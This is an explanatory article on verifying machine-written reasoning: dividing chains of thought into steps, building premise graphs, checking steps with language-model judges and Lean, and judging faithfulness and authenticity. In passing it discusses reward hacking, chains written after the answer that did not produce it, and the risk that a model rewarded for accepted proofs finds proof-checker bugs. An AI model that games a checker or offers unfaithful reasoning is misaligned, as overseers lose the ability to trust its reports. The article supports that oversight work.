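# Proof of reasoning: dividing machine-written reasoning into steps, checking them and tracing where they came from

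## What a proof of reasoning would have to show

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out their working before they answer a question. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Readers tend to assume that it forms an argument for the answer and that the model reached the answer by following it. Proof of reasoning is a working term for evidence that would confirm both assumptions and that someone else could check.

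### How a language model writes a chain of thought

A language model takes in the text so far, called the context, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The program then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation, thousands of times for a long answer.

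The same loop produces a chain of thought. Users first obtained chains by putting a few worked examples before the question, which the model then answered in the same style. Developers now train models to write chains by default. In one common method, described by Jurafsky and Martin, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as how many cups of seed Herman needs to feed the birds for three months. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make correct responses more likely. A reward that depends only on the final answer does not directly reward or penalise the steps before it, and Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* that such training can favour steps that reach the right answer through invalid logic.

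Every token of the chain is added to the context, so the chain can affect the answer. The model draws its answer from p(answer | question, chain), the probability of each possible answer given the question and the chain. This formula holds whether a different chain would change the probabilities completely or hardly at all.

### Right answers and faulty steps

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured how often a right answer comes with faulty working. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve, in numbered steps, 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of the 237 solutions, two language models did the same for all 237, and the lead author settled the disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 contained an error. A checker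 that only compared final answers with the key would miss all 24. It would still have a balanced accuracy of 0.888 (chance is 0.5) at separating flawed solutions from clean ones, because most flawed solutions also end in a wrong answer.

Most of the 24 errors were harmless. Eight were in approaches that the model was only exploring or later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation mistakes that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer.

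In *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a benchmark of reasoning over supplied documents, 49.5% of the chains with at least one step that the documents did not support still reached the right answer. The matching share of flawed physics solutions is 24 in 107, or 22%. Pham and colleagues built their test set from chains on which automatic judges disagreed, so their figure describes hard cases and probably not ordinary use. How often a right answer comes from a bad argument depends heavily on the task and on which errors count.

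### Five questions

The phrase "proof of reasoning" has no settled meaning, and the meaning of "reasoning" is not much more settled. Lawrence and Maasch (2026), in *What is AI reasoning?*, complain that AI researchers define reasoning loosely or not at all, then treat good test scores as evidence that it has occurred. They define reasoning as a process of applying rules exactly, which an answer alone cannot show.

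Several neighbouring terms cover part of the ground. The system in *Proof of Thought* (2024) translates a problem into formal logic and hands it to a theorem prover, a program that checks whether conclusions follow. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PCRLLM*, use "proof-carrying reasoning" for chains in which every step states its premises, its rule and its conclusion, and they concede that the exact origin of each premise is difficult to trace. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, call an answer with a machine-checkable proof attached "proof-carrying output", and at least one project has taken Proof-of-Reasoning as its name. Someone who wants to know both whether an argument holds and whether the model relied on it needs a wider definition. On that definition, a proof of reasoning answers five questions:

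1. What are the steps, and which premises does each one rely on?
2. Does each step follow from its premises?
3. Where did each step and each premise come from?
4. Did the written steps produce the answer?
5. Is the record authentic and complete?

A step is a unit of the chain that draws a conclusion. A premise is any statement that a step relies on, whether it comes from the question, a source, an earlier step or background knowledge. A step is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even when those premises are false. A chain is causally faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. A document is authentic if its text is what the model wrote on that occasion and nobody has altered it.

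### A worked example

Suppose someone has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 10 pencils. A model writes four lines to work out how many remain.

| Line of the chain | What it relies on | What uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36 | "3 boxes" and "12 pencils" in the question; multiplication | the next two lines |
| 36 is even | the 36 above; the meaning of "even" | nothing |
| 36 − 10 = 26 | the 36 above; "10" in the question; subtraction | the answer |
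| The answer is 26 | the 26 above; what the question asks for | the reader |

Drawing an arrow from each line of the table to every line that uses it produces a dependency graph. One path runs from the multiplication through the subtraction to the answer. Another runs from the multiplication to "36 is even" and stops there. The argument for 26 would still hold if that line were deleted, or even if it read "36 is odd", which is roughly the situation in the physics solutions whose only error was in a side remark. Ling and colleagues make a similar distinction between steps that are wrong in themselves and chains whose steps fit together badly because some are missing or redundant.

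All four lines are valid, but the chain leaves out some premises. "3 × 12 = 36" gives the number of pencils only if each of the three boxes holds 12, and the subtraction makes sense only if the 10 pencils came out of those boxes. Human readers supply these premises without noticing, but someone has to write them down before a program can check the argument formally.

The origins differ from line to line and even within a line. The "12" comes from the question, and the "36" in the subtraction comes from the line that computed it. Multiplication isn't in the question; the model learned it from some unknown part of its vast training text. If the model had called a calculator, the 36 would have come from a tool.

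It is harder to tell whether these lines produced the answer. With a sum this small, the model could have reached 26 while processing the question and written the working afterwards. In one case reported in *MicroLens* (2026), a tool for reading a model's internal state ranked "Canberra", the eventual answer, first at the question mark, before the model had written any reasoning. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) cautions, however, that an answer readable from the internal state need not be a decision. The dependency graph doesn't help, because it maps the argument and not the computation. "36 is even" contributes nothing to the argument, but its tokens are in the context when the model computes the next line and might affect it.

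A proof of reasoning would also have to show that the record is authentic and complete. If the developer tidies the log by deleting "36 is even", the remaining lines still make a valid argument, but the log is no longer authentic. If the model first wrote "3 + 12 = 15" and then started again, a log that contains only the second attempt is incomplete, even though every line in it is genuine.

### Valid, true, faithful, authentic

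Small changes to the example show that none of these properties guarantees the others. Suppose the model misreads 12 as 14 and writes 3 × 14 = 42 and 42 − 10 = 32. Each step follows from the one before, so the chain is valid, but the answer is wrong because a premise is false. A checker that doesn't verify the premises would accept the chain.

The reverse case, a true answer from an invalid chain, occurred twice among the solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected. One question was which parameter of a violin model changes when a mute is put on the bridge, and whether the last member of the group (μ, a₂, f₂) goes up or down. The language model answered "down" and gave as its reason that the amplitude a₂ decreases. The last member is the resonance frequency f₂, which also falls because the mute adds mass. The other question was how many eigenvalues of a certain kind are below 14. The language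 model's solution relied on the non-zero ones coming in identical pairs. The two that mattered are actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but the count was still right because both are below 14.

A model can also write a valid chain after it already has the answer. If it is given the number 26 and asked to show the working, it may well write the same four lines about pencils, character for character. The argument is just as good, but the lines did not produce the answer. Since the two texts are identical, inspecting the text alone cannot establish causal faithfulness.

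The literature does not always distinguish causal faithfulness from validity. Perrier (2025), in *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, compares a faithful chain to a well-typed program, whose parts fit together by formal rules, and treats successful conversion into such a form as evidence of faithfulness. Reasoning that a model wrote on request but did not use could pass that test as easily as reasoning it relied on. Pham and colleagues more carefully distinguish process faithfulness, another name for causal faithfulness, from context faithfulness, which means that the source documents support each step. They note that a step can have either one without the other.

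Authenticity is the easiest of the four to mistake for something stronger. If a model writes "3 × 12 = 38" and the operator stores the log with a timestamp and a digital signature, anyone can confirm that the text has not changed since the operator signed it, even though the correct product is 36.

### Who needs which evidence

Mathematicians have the most developed idea of what they want from a proof of reasoning. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can personally verify every result. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, calls for action on the use of AI in research. According to the London Mathematical Society's summary, the declaration's concerns include the reliability and attribution of automatically generated results.

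A case from August 2026 shows why attribution needs its own evidence. OpenAI published ten AI-generated results with formalizations in Lean, a program that checks proofs by fixed rules (Willison, 2026). Within days, mathematicians were objecting to how the results credited earlier work. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. One of them, on how densely balls can fill a box in a thousand or more dimensions, depended on an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and would make small updates to the paper. A proof assistant can confirm every line of such a proof without any information about who first thought of it. Readers of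 AI-written mathematics therefore need evidence of both validity and origin. They mostly don't need evidence of causal faithfulness, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out which programs fall outside the American definition of a medical device. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), one criterion is that the software must be meant to let a clinician "independently review the basis for the recommendations" and so avoid relying primarily on them. To do this, a clinician needs to see the premises and their sources, such as the test results and guidelines used. A lawyer checking a memo likewise needs to see which statutes and cases support it. *VeriCoT*, a method tested on legal and biomedical questions,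 states the premises of each step in ordinary language so that people can spot the ungrounded ones.

Developers who debug a model may already know that a step is wrong and want to know why the model wrote it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* argues for looking inside the model because checks on its outputs give little insight into why a computation fails. Developers also use reasoning chains from one model to train another, and Ling and colleagues point out that flawed steps become a risk there even when the final answers are right.

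Auditors examine systems they did not build, often from records that the operator supplies, so they must first establish that the records are authentic and complete. They also have more reason than most to ask whether the written steps produced the answer. Yeadon and colleagues compare a right answer from a broken argument to reward hacking, in which a system achieves an acceptable output by a process its designers did not want. A clinician can often judge a recommendation on its stated grounds without knowing how the model produced it, but an auditor looking for a hidden process cannot, because the stated grounds may be sound and still have had nothing to do with the output.

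## Dividing a chain into steps and finding what each step depends on

The four lines about pencils came already divided into steps, but most chains don't. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divided the text that the open model QwQ-32B wrote while solving problems from a mathematics competition into about 456 steps per problem. Many such steps are plans, doubts or repetitions, and some are conclusions that the model drops a few lines later. Before checking a text like this, someone has to decide where each step ends and which earlier steps it depends on. Both decisions affect which errors a checker can find.

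### One passage cut four ways

Consider this attempt to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n:

> If n is a multiple of 4, n² is even, so n² + n is even. If n is odd, n² is odd, so n² + n is even.

The proof skips even numbers that aren't multiples of 4, such as 2, 6 and 10. The statement is also true for those numbers, but the passage doesn't show it. Whether a checker detects the gap depends on the unit it checks.

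| Unit | What the passage becomes | What checking each unit finds |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence, cut at the full stop | Two conditional statements | Both are true, and the gap stays hidden |
| Single claim | Four claims, such as "n² is odd", each with its condition attached | All four are true, and the gap stays hidden |
| Block | The whole passage, with the statement it should prove | A careful checker can find the gap, but nothing points to it |
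| Transition between proof states | A move from the original goal to two cases, then the moves inside each case | The first move needs every whole number to be a multiple of 4 or odd, which fails at 2 |

Splitting a chain at punctuation takes the least computation because it needs no model, but one sentence can contain two steps. Lee and colleagues usually treat a sentence as one step, yet they split "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" in two because the first half is a result and the second half is a plan.

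Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) extracted single claims, such as "The cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9", from the reasoning that models wrote while solving grid puzzles like Sudoku. Stating the solution of one ordinary Sudoku takes 81 such claims, however few sentences the model uses. The program that runs the puzzle can then check automatically whether each claim is correct, but a lucky guess also passes. A language model has to reconstruct how each claim was reached by working out which rule and which earlier claims led to it. The researchers inspected 200 of these reconstructions and found 75.5% fully correct, counting a single missing premise as a failure.

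The unit in the last row of the table comes from proof assistants. A proof state consists of the assumptions available at some point in a proof and the goal that remains. In *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model splits a written proof into small substeps, under instructions not to repair errors, and then writes out the state before and after each one. The transition between the two states may add a fact, rewrite an expression, replace the goal or split it into cases, and each kind has its own obligation. A new fact must follow from the earlier assumptions. Proving a new goal must be enough to prove the old one, and a set of cases must cover every possibility. If a substep both adds a fact and changes the goal, the system checks the fact first, so that the proof can't rely on it before it has been supported.

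Wang and colleagues give another reason for using units this small. Suppose a proof derives b from a and then c from b. A powerful automatic prover might show directly that c follows from a. That result is correct, but it leaves both written steps unchecked, and either could be wrong.

### From a chain to a dependency graph

Steps in a chain come one after another, but a step seldom needs everything before it. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, call a chain with its premises marked a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC. For each step sᵢ they look for a set Pᵢ of earlier steps with two properties. Write F for a function that returns 1 if a step is verifiable from the given premises and 0 if it isn't. Then:

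- F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1, so the premises are sufficient;
- F(sᵢ | Pᵢ without sⱼ) = 0 for every sⱼ in Pᵢ, so each premise is necessary.

In the pencil example, this test keeps the multiplication as a premise of the subtraction and drops "36 is even". Premises always come earlier in the chain, so the resulting dependency graph can't contain a loop.

The definition can allow more than one dependency graph, each showing one way to support the steps. If the model had also written 12 + 12 + 12 = 36, either that line or the multiplication would be a minimal set for the subtraction. In practice, F is also a language model's judgement, so two models may produce different graphs for the same text.

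To measure how well models find premises, Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset of solutions that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote to problems from four mathematics collections. OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the premises and errors in these solutions. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with the premises in 4 of them and with the error labels in 5. Measured against o1-preview's labels, the larger Llama 3.1 70B found 96% to 98% of the premises, depending on the collection, and 70% to 81% of the premises it named were right. The first figure matters more because a missing premise can make a good step impossible to verify, while an extra one gives the checker something irrelevant to read.

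Those results came from asking the model for all of a step's premises at once. Asking about every pair of steps separately takes many more calls and worked worse. On correct solutions to grade-school problems, the share of premises named by GPT-4o that were right fell from 89% to 75%. The model often marked a step's indirect ancestors as premises, as if the answer to the pencil problem depended directly on the multiplication.

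The graph lets us distinguish two kinds of wrong step. Suppose the model writes 3 × 12 = 38 and continues with 38 − 10 = 28. The subtraction is valid, but 28 is the wrong number of pencils. Mukherjee and colleagues call the first line a native error and the second an accumulation error, which they define as a valid step with at least one incorrect premise. Someone repairing the chain has to correct the multiplication and redo the subtraction, but has no reason to look for a mistake in how the model subtracts. Many evaluations miss this distinction because they stop at the first wrong step.

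PARC checks each step's calculation in isolation and its logic against its premises. It then finds accumulation errors by tracing which later steps depend on the ones that failed. On incorrect solutions to grade-school problems, Llama 3.1 70B recognised 12% of accumulation errors when it read the whole preceding text and 58% with this method. For GPT-4o the figures were 13% and 45%. The comparison slightly favours PARC, because a model reading the full text has to both detect the original error and label its consequences correctly, while PARC assigns that label mechanically.

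The method also made checkers mark more correct steps as wrong. In the same set of incorrect solutions, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the correct steps fell from 97% to 89%. The drop was larger for the small Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy on solutions without any errors fell from 92% to 65%.

### How much of the chain the checker should see

PARC shows the checker as little context as possible. In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues treat the amount of context and the size of the unit being checked as separate choices, and argue that the best combination depends on how tightly structured the reasoning is.

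Their most structured test is a triangle of sums. The top row contains a few four-digit numbers, and each row below it contains the sums of neighbouring pairs, down to a single number. Eight starting numbers require 28 additions. In about half of the triangles, the researchers changed one digit of one sum. The model Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.5 when it read a whole eight-number triangle at once, and 98.1 when it checked each addition separately and saw only the two numbers involved. The score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of correct triangles the model accepted and the percentage of faulty ones in which it located the first error. The rules of the triangle fix the dependency graph, so nobody has to guess it.

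Ordinary prose doesn't come with such rules. For ProcessBench, a collection of model-written solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, Fang and colleagues therefore used whole paragraphs as units and showed the checker every earlier paragraph that had passed. With Qwen2.5-32B as the checker, this compared well with both PARC and a single reading of the whole solution:

| Problems | Single reading | PARC | Paragraphs with all earlier text |
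|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school (GSM8K) | 59.8 | 70.0 | 78.1 |
| Competition (MATH) | 49.4 | 66.5 | 72.7 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that extracting minimal premises from loose prose is too fragile. Their evidence is only suggestive, because they took the PARC scores from a public rebuttal by its authors instead of rerunning the method, so differences in prompts could account for part of the gap. Unlike PARC, their own method gives the checker all the earlier text and so doesn't identify which earlier paragraph a failed paragraph relied on. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants to find errors, but a proof of reasoning has to show what each step depends on.

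### Pseudo-Formalization

Both approaches use the chain's original wording. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model rewrite a proof so that every part states its own premises. The rewritten proof is still in ordinary mathematical language but has the modular structure of a formal proof.

Each module is a triple (P, c, π), where P is a set of premises, c is a conclusion and π is the argument from P to c. Two graphs connect the modules. The first, G, has an arrow from module A to module B whenever A's argument uses B's conclusion. (Arrows in the pencil example point the other way.) The second, T, represents scope, meaning which assumptions a module inherits from the part of the proof that contains it.

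The case "n is odd" in the earlier passage shows the difference. It could become a proposition with two lemmas inside it, "n² is odd" and "n² + n is even". Both lemmas inherit the assumption that n is odd, so T links each of them to the proposition. The second lemma invokes the first, so G links those two. A module may use its own premises and those of everything above it in T:

available premises of module i = Pᵢ ∪ (the premises of all ancestors of i in T)

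G must not contain loops, or two modules could each be valid on the assumption that the other was. T must be a forest, in which every module has at most one parent, so that a module can't inherit "n is odd" from one parent and "n is even" from another.

Once the modules are in place, a language model checks them one at a time, which Barkallah and colleagues call block verification. For each module, the model reads the available premises, the conclusion and the argument, along with the premises and conclusions of any modules that the argument invokes. It assumes that the invoked modules are correct and decides whether the argument establishes the conclusion, including whether the premises of each invoked module hold at the point of use. Each verdict depends on that assumption, but the verdicts can be combined because G has no loops. If every module passes, those that invoke nothing are established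 first, then those that invoke only established modules, and so on up to the theorem.

One example is a model-written solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An early part showed that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all non-zero members of S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The rewritten proof put the early result and the lemma together in one check, and the model caught the error.

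#### The theorem on context length

Language models tend to perform worse as their input grows, so Barkallah and colleagues prove a bound on how much text one check requires. Suppose that in a proof of n modules the premises, the conclusion and the argument of each module have length at most L, and that no module has more than D ancestors in T. Then a checker can verify the proof with n calls, each using a context of length at most

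c · L(L + D + 1),

where c is a constant that depends on the checking procedure and not on n.

The bound comes from counting what one check must include. A module inherits premises from at most D ancestors. It can invoke at most L other modules, because its argument has at most L characters and naming each module takes at least one. Together with the module itself, that makes at most L + D + 1 items, each with length proportional to L. The rest of the derivation uses an earlier result that a network of fixed size can imitate any fixed checking procedure by writing out intermediate steps. Reading the whole proof at once, by contrast, requires a context that grows in proportion to n.

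The theorem limits only the length of the input, so the verdicts could still be wrong. It also assumes that somebody has already divided the proof into short modules. If the central lemma of a proof takes ten dense pages that nobody can divide, L is ten pages and the bound is of little use. In the experiments on competition problems, at least, individual checks did not get longer as the proofs did.

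#### Results and ablations

After the individual checks, the model reads all the error reports in another call, decides which objections are serious and assigns them to places in the original proof. The whole procedure runs several times, and an error counts if any run finds it.

Barkallah and colleagues first tested their modular method on Hard2Verify, which has 200 model-written solutions to olympiad and university competition problems. After eight runs, the modular method and a plain judge (the same model reading the original solution) had both found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method raised 28% fewer false alarms per solution. When asked only whether a solution contained any error, the modular method found more of the flawed solutions than the judge did but was not consistently more precise.

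The test on research mathematics used 100 arXiv papers whose authors had later reported a mistake in a particular lemma or theorem, 109 mistakes in all. The modular method found more of them than the plain judge and raised fewer other objections, but after eight runs both methods still missed roughly 40% of the mistakes, and both flagged several other places in each paper. Some of those objections may be right, since the authors reported only the mistakes they knew about and chose to mention. Some of the matches may be luck, because a checker got credit for naming the right lemma or theorem even if it gave the wrong reason.

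A smaller test also required the methods to give the right reason for each error. It used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had described 24 errors. A single run of the modular method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for the plain judge. About three quarters of each method's objections were correct.

Barkallah and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, again on Hard2Verify. To test whether it succeeded because many small checks are better than one large check, they graded each step of the original solution separately, with the full solution as context. This took about as many calls as checking the modules, but the checker became cautious and missed many errors. It needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many errors as the plain judge found in one call. Grading each step with only the problem statement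 for context was worse on every measure. Part of that failure was inevitable, because Hard2Verify counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error. A checker that never sees the earlier step can't detect these errors, which PARC calls accumulation errors.

The rewriting, however, helped by itself. A model that read the whole rewritten proof in one call did better than the plain judge, though not as well as the full method. Stating the premises of each part evidently matters more than the number of calls. But when the researchers accepted every objection from the individual checks without the final review, the method did worse than the plain judge. The separate verdicts are therefore too noisy to use as evidence without a review.

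### Chains that double back

Each module in a polished proof leads toward the theorem. A reasoning model, by contrast, writes out one approach, questions it, then goes back and tries another before it reaches an answer. A graph that contains only premises and conclusions cannot represent most of this.

Lee and colleagues designed ReasoningFlow for such texts. It has eight kinds of step, including reasoning, planning, assumption and reflection, and fourteen kinds of arrow. An "infer" arrow runs from a premise to a result, as in PARC. An "attack" arrow runs from a statement to a later one that contradicts or corrects it, and a "backtrack" arrow runs from a plan to the alternative that replaces it. Only some of the arrows express logical support. The step labels also let a checker treat assumptions differently from ordinary claims. This matters in a proof by contradiction, which begins by assuming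 something untrue that the checker would otherwise report as an error.

Four of the researchers first annotated 31 traces (about 2,100 steps) by hand, with two people working independently on each trace. Their agreement was high, at 0.89 for the kinds of step and 0.92 for the arrows between steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But one of them had divided the traces into steps beforehand, and all four used that division. The figures therefore measure agreement on what a step does and what it connects to, but not on where to divide the text.

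Language models then annotated 1,260 traces, containing about 248,000 steps in total, from five models working on mathematics, science and debating questions. Steps had an average of 1.3 to 2 incoming arrows. Long chains are therefore sparse graphs, in which a step depends directly on very few earlier steps.

Models corrected themselves in passing about 19 times per trace and went back over a finished answer 6 times. One model calculated the weight of a chemical group as "16 + 13 = 31", then replaced this with 16 + 29 = 45. When a later step explicitly corrected an earlier one, the original was right 64% of the time and the correction 84% of the time.

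This habit means that an error in a chain often has no bearing on the final answer. Among the wrong steps in the reasoning models' traces, 79.6% had no path to the final answer, 6.0% were connected to a correct answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. This fits the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues examined, where most errors in solutions with right answers were harmless.

The figure of 79.6% depends on the accuracy of the arrows, which a language model drew. On the traces annotated by hand, its arrows scored 0.65 on a measure that counts both missing and superfluous arrows. They scored 0.87 on 30 other traces, but there the researchers corrected the model's output instead of starting from scratch, and they may have missed some of its mistakes. If the model misses an arrow, an error that affected the answer can look unused, so the true share may be lower than 79.6%. Still, many arrows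 would have to be missing to reverse the finding that most errors don't affect the answer.

In a proof of reasoning, a checker can start at the final answer, follow the arrows of support backwards and examine only the steps it reaches. These steps form the argument that the text offers for the answer. The checker skips abandoned attempts, which stay in the record. The arrows are not reliable evidence of cause, and Lee and colleagues found that they match poorly with measurements of how strongly one step influenced the writing of another.

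### How small a step has to be

FaithSieve provides the most direct evidence on step size. Wang and colleagues measured how often the system correctly identified the first wrong step, or recognised that there was none, on 350 olympiad problems. With GPT-5.4, it succeeded in 81.4% of cases. When they removed the transitions and had it use the original, larger steps, it succeeded in 60.9%.

Large steps can't fully explain the drop, because GPT-5.4 did better with no division of its own, scoring 72.3% by simply reading the proof and naming the first error. Wang and colleagues designed the rest of the system for transitions, and it probably works badly with anything else. Keeping the transitions but removing all formal checking better isolates the effect of step size. GPT-5.4 then scored 73.4%, barely more than by direct reading, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B rose from 53.7% to 71.1%. Small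 steps helped the weaker checker a great deal, but they helped the stronger one mainly when a program could verify them formally.

Division can also alter a proof's errors, and it takes much more computing. Two experts examined 50 of the system's decompositions and concluded that 43 had preserved the first error of the original proof. In the other seven, a checker could check the decomposition perfectly and still give the wrong verdict on the original. FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens per problem with GPT-5.4, 137 times as many as direct reading. The extra computing isn't the only reason it does better, though. On another set of 200 problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored 61% with FaithSieve and 51% when the researchers used the same number of tokens for 241 direct readings and took the most common verdict.

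The right size for a step depends on the purpose. A step is small enough when the checker can reliably decide whether it follows from its stated premises. For a strong language model, that may be a paragraph, and for a calculator, it is one operation. Dividing the step further only adds work and more chances to change the meaning.

Dividing a chain more finely still leaves some rule to take on trust between one line and the next. The line 3 × 12 = 36 can become 12 + 12 = 24 and 24 + 12 = 36. Each addition can then become a series of operations on digits, and those can become statements about what numbers are, but every version needs a rule to get from line to line.

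Lewis Carroll showed what happens if one tries to write that rule down as a further premise. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue published in the philosophical journal *Mind* in 1895, the two characters discuss an argument from geometry:

- A: Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

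The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him by logic to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant a further statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z, and asks why he should, given these three premises. Achilles adds D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants that too, and the list of premises grows without end, but he never accepts Z.

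The usual reply is that Achilles made his mistake when he wrote down C. A premise is a statement, whereas an inference rule is permission to move from some statements to another. Achilles needs a rule that lets anyone who has "if X, then Y" and X write down Y. That rule gets him from A and B to Z. Nobody can get there without following a rule, however many premises they accept. We can argue for a rule, for example by proving that it never leads from truths to a falsehood, but that proof has to use rules too.

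A decomposition should list the facts a step depends on, such as that each box holds 12 pencils. But listing the rule that lets the model replace 3 × 12 with 36 as another premise wouldn't help, because the model would then need a further rule that allows it to use that premise. Every decomposition therefore relies on some rules that it applies without proving them.

The methods differ in how openly they draw this line. Berdoz and colleagues listed the permitted rules for each puzzle, so anyone can read them and object. In PARC and Pseudo-Formalization, a language model makes the final decision on whether a conclusion follows. Its rules aren't written down, and it may not apply the same ones each time. The choice of rules can matter even among experts. Intuitionist mathematicians, for instance, don't in general accept a proof that proves a statement by refuting its negation. They could agree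 with every step and arrow in a dependency graph and still reject the conclusion, so whoever offers the graph as evidence has to state which rules it assumes.

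## Checking steps with proof assistants and logic solvers

A formal proof is a text in a formal language in which every line is an axiom, an assumption or the result of applying one of a fixed list of rules to earlier lines. Finding such a proof can take great ingenuity, but a program can check it just by confirming that each rule produces the line that cites it. Proof assistants check complete proofs in this way, while logic solvers take a single step and determine whether it follows, without being given a proof.

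### Formal proofs and the kernel

Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*. The rule that Achilles needed against the Tortoise takes three lines of it:

```
theorem detach (X Y : Prop)
    (f : X → Y) (x : X) : Y :=
  f x
```

The first line names the theorem and lets X and Y stand for any two statements. The second assumes f, a proof that X implies Y, and x, a proof of X, and gives Y as the conclusion. The third line is the proof, which applies f to x. In Lean, a proof of "X implies Y" is a function that turns any proof of X into a proof of Y, so the result is a proof of Y. If the last line were only `x`, Lean would reject it, because x proves X and the theorem's conclusion is Y. Lean can apply f to x because its designers built that rule into the program.

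The kernel is the part of Lean that applies the built-in rules. People seldom write a long proof in the form that the kernel reads. Instead, they use tactics, which are programs that search for parts of a proof, or they ask a language model. In *Lean*, notes from a course at MIT, Freer and Subramanian (2026) compare this to cryptography, where one party produces a certificate and another checks it. Whatever finds the proof has to output all of it, and the kernel then checks the whole proof without using any information about how it was found. A faulty tactic or model can waste time, but it can't make a correct kernel accept an invalid proof.

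Users therefore need to trust only the kernel, not the search. Lean's main kernel has about 8,000 lines of code, which a few specialists can read, whereas nobody can confirm that a language model reasons correctly by reading its parameters. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a teaching text from Peano Lab, describes the same division of labour, in which the tactic engine proposes proofs and the kernel accepts or rejects them.

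A reader should also check which axioms a proof uses. One of Lean's three standard axioms, the axiom of choice, lets someone prove that something exists without constructing it, which an intuitionist would not accept. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on. It also shows any use of `sorry`, a placeholder that lets Lean process an unfinished proof.

In July 2026 Lean's kernel turned out to have a serious bug. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It contained no placeholders and Lean accepted it, but it was invalid. Lean's developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traced this to an error in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of False, from which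 any statement follows, and the developers released a fix an hour after his report.

A second checker written by someone else is a partial safeguard. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs, did not have this bug. But nanoda had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) instead proves parts of the kernel correct in Lean itself, which has already exposed one bug. An honest mistake in a proof is very unlikely to trigger a bug like the one in July. A language model rewarded for every accepted proof is a greater worry, since it may find such bugs by trial and error.

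### How much AI-written mathematics comes with Lean code

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the release includes Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that around 45% of the papers have some Lean code. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate. The first percentage is of papers and the second is of results, and these totals differ because OpenAI often published several papers on one problem.

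OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. The cause was a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. A proof assistant's kernel would reject a proof containing that kind of error.

Lean code published with a paper doesn't always cover the paper's main claim. Buzzard counts 290 theorems in the release that come with code, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4, and OpenAI had never said that it covered more. The conjecture itself rests on the written argument. The company's December papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture have a similar gap. As GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional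 Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains, Lean accepted a proof that one counterexample exists, while the papers also claim that there are infinitely many. One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the stronger result depends on the written argument.

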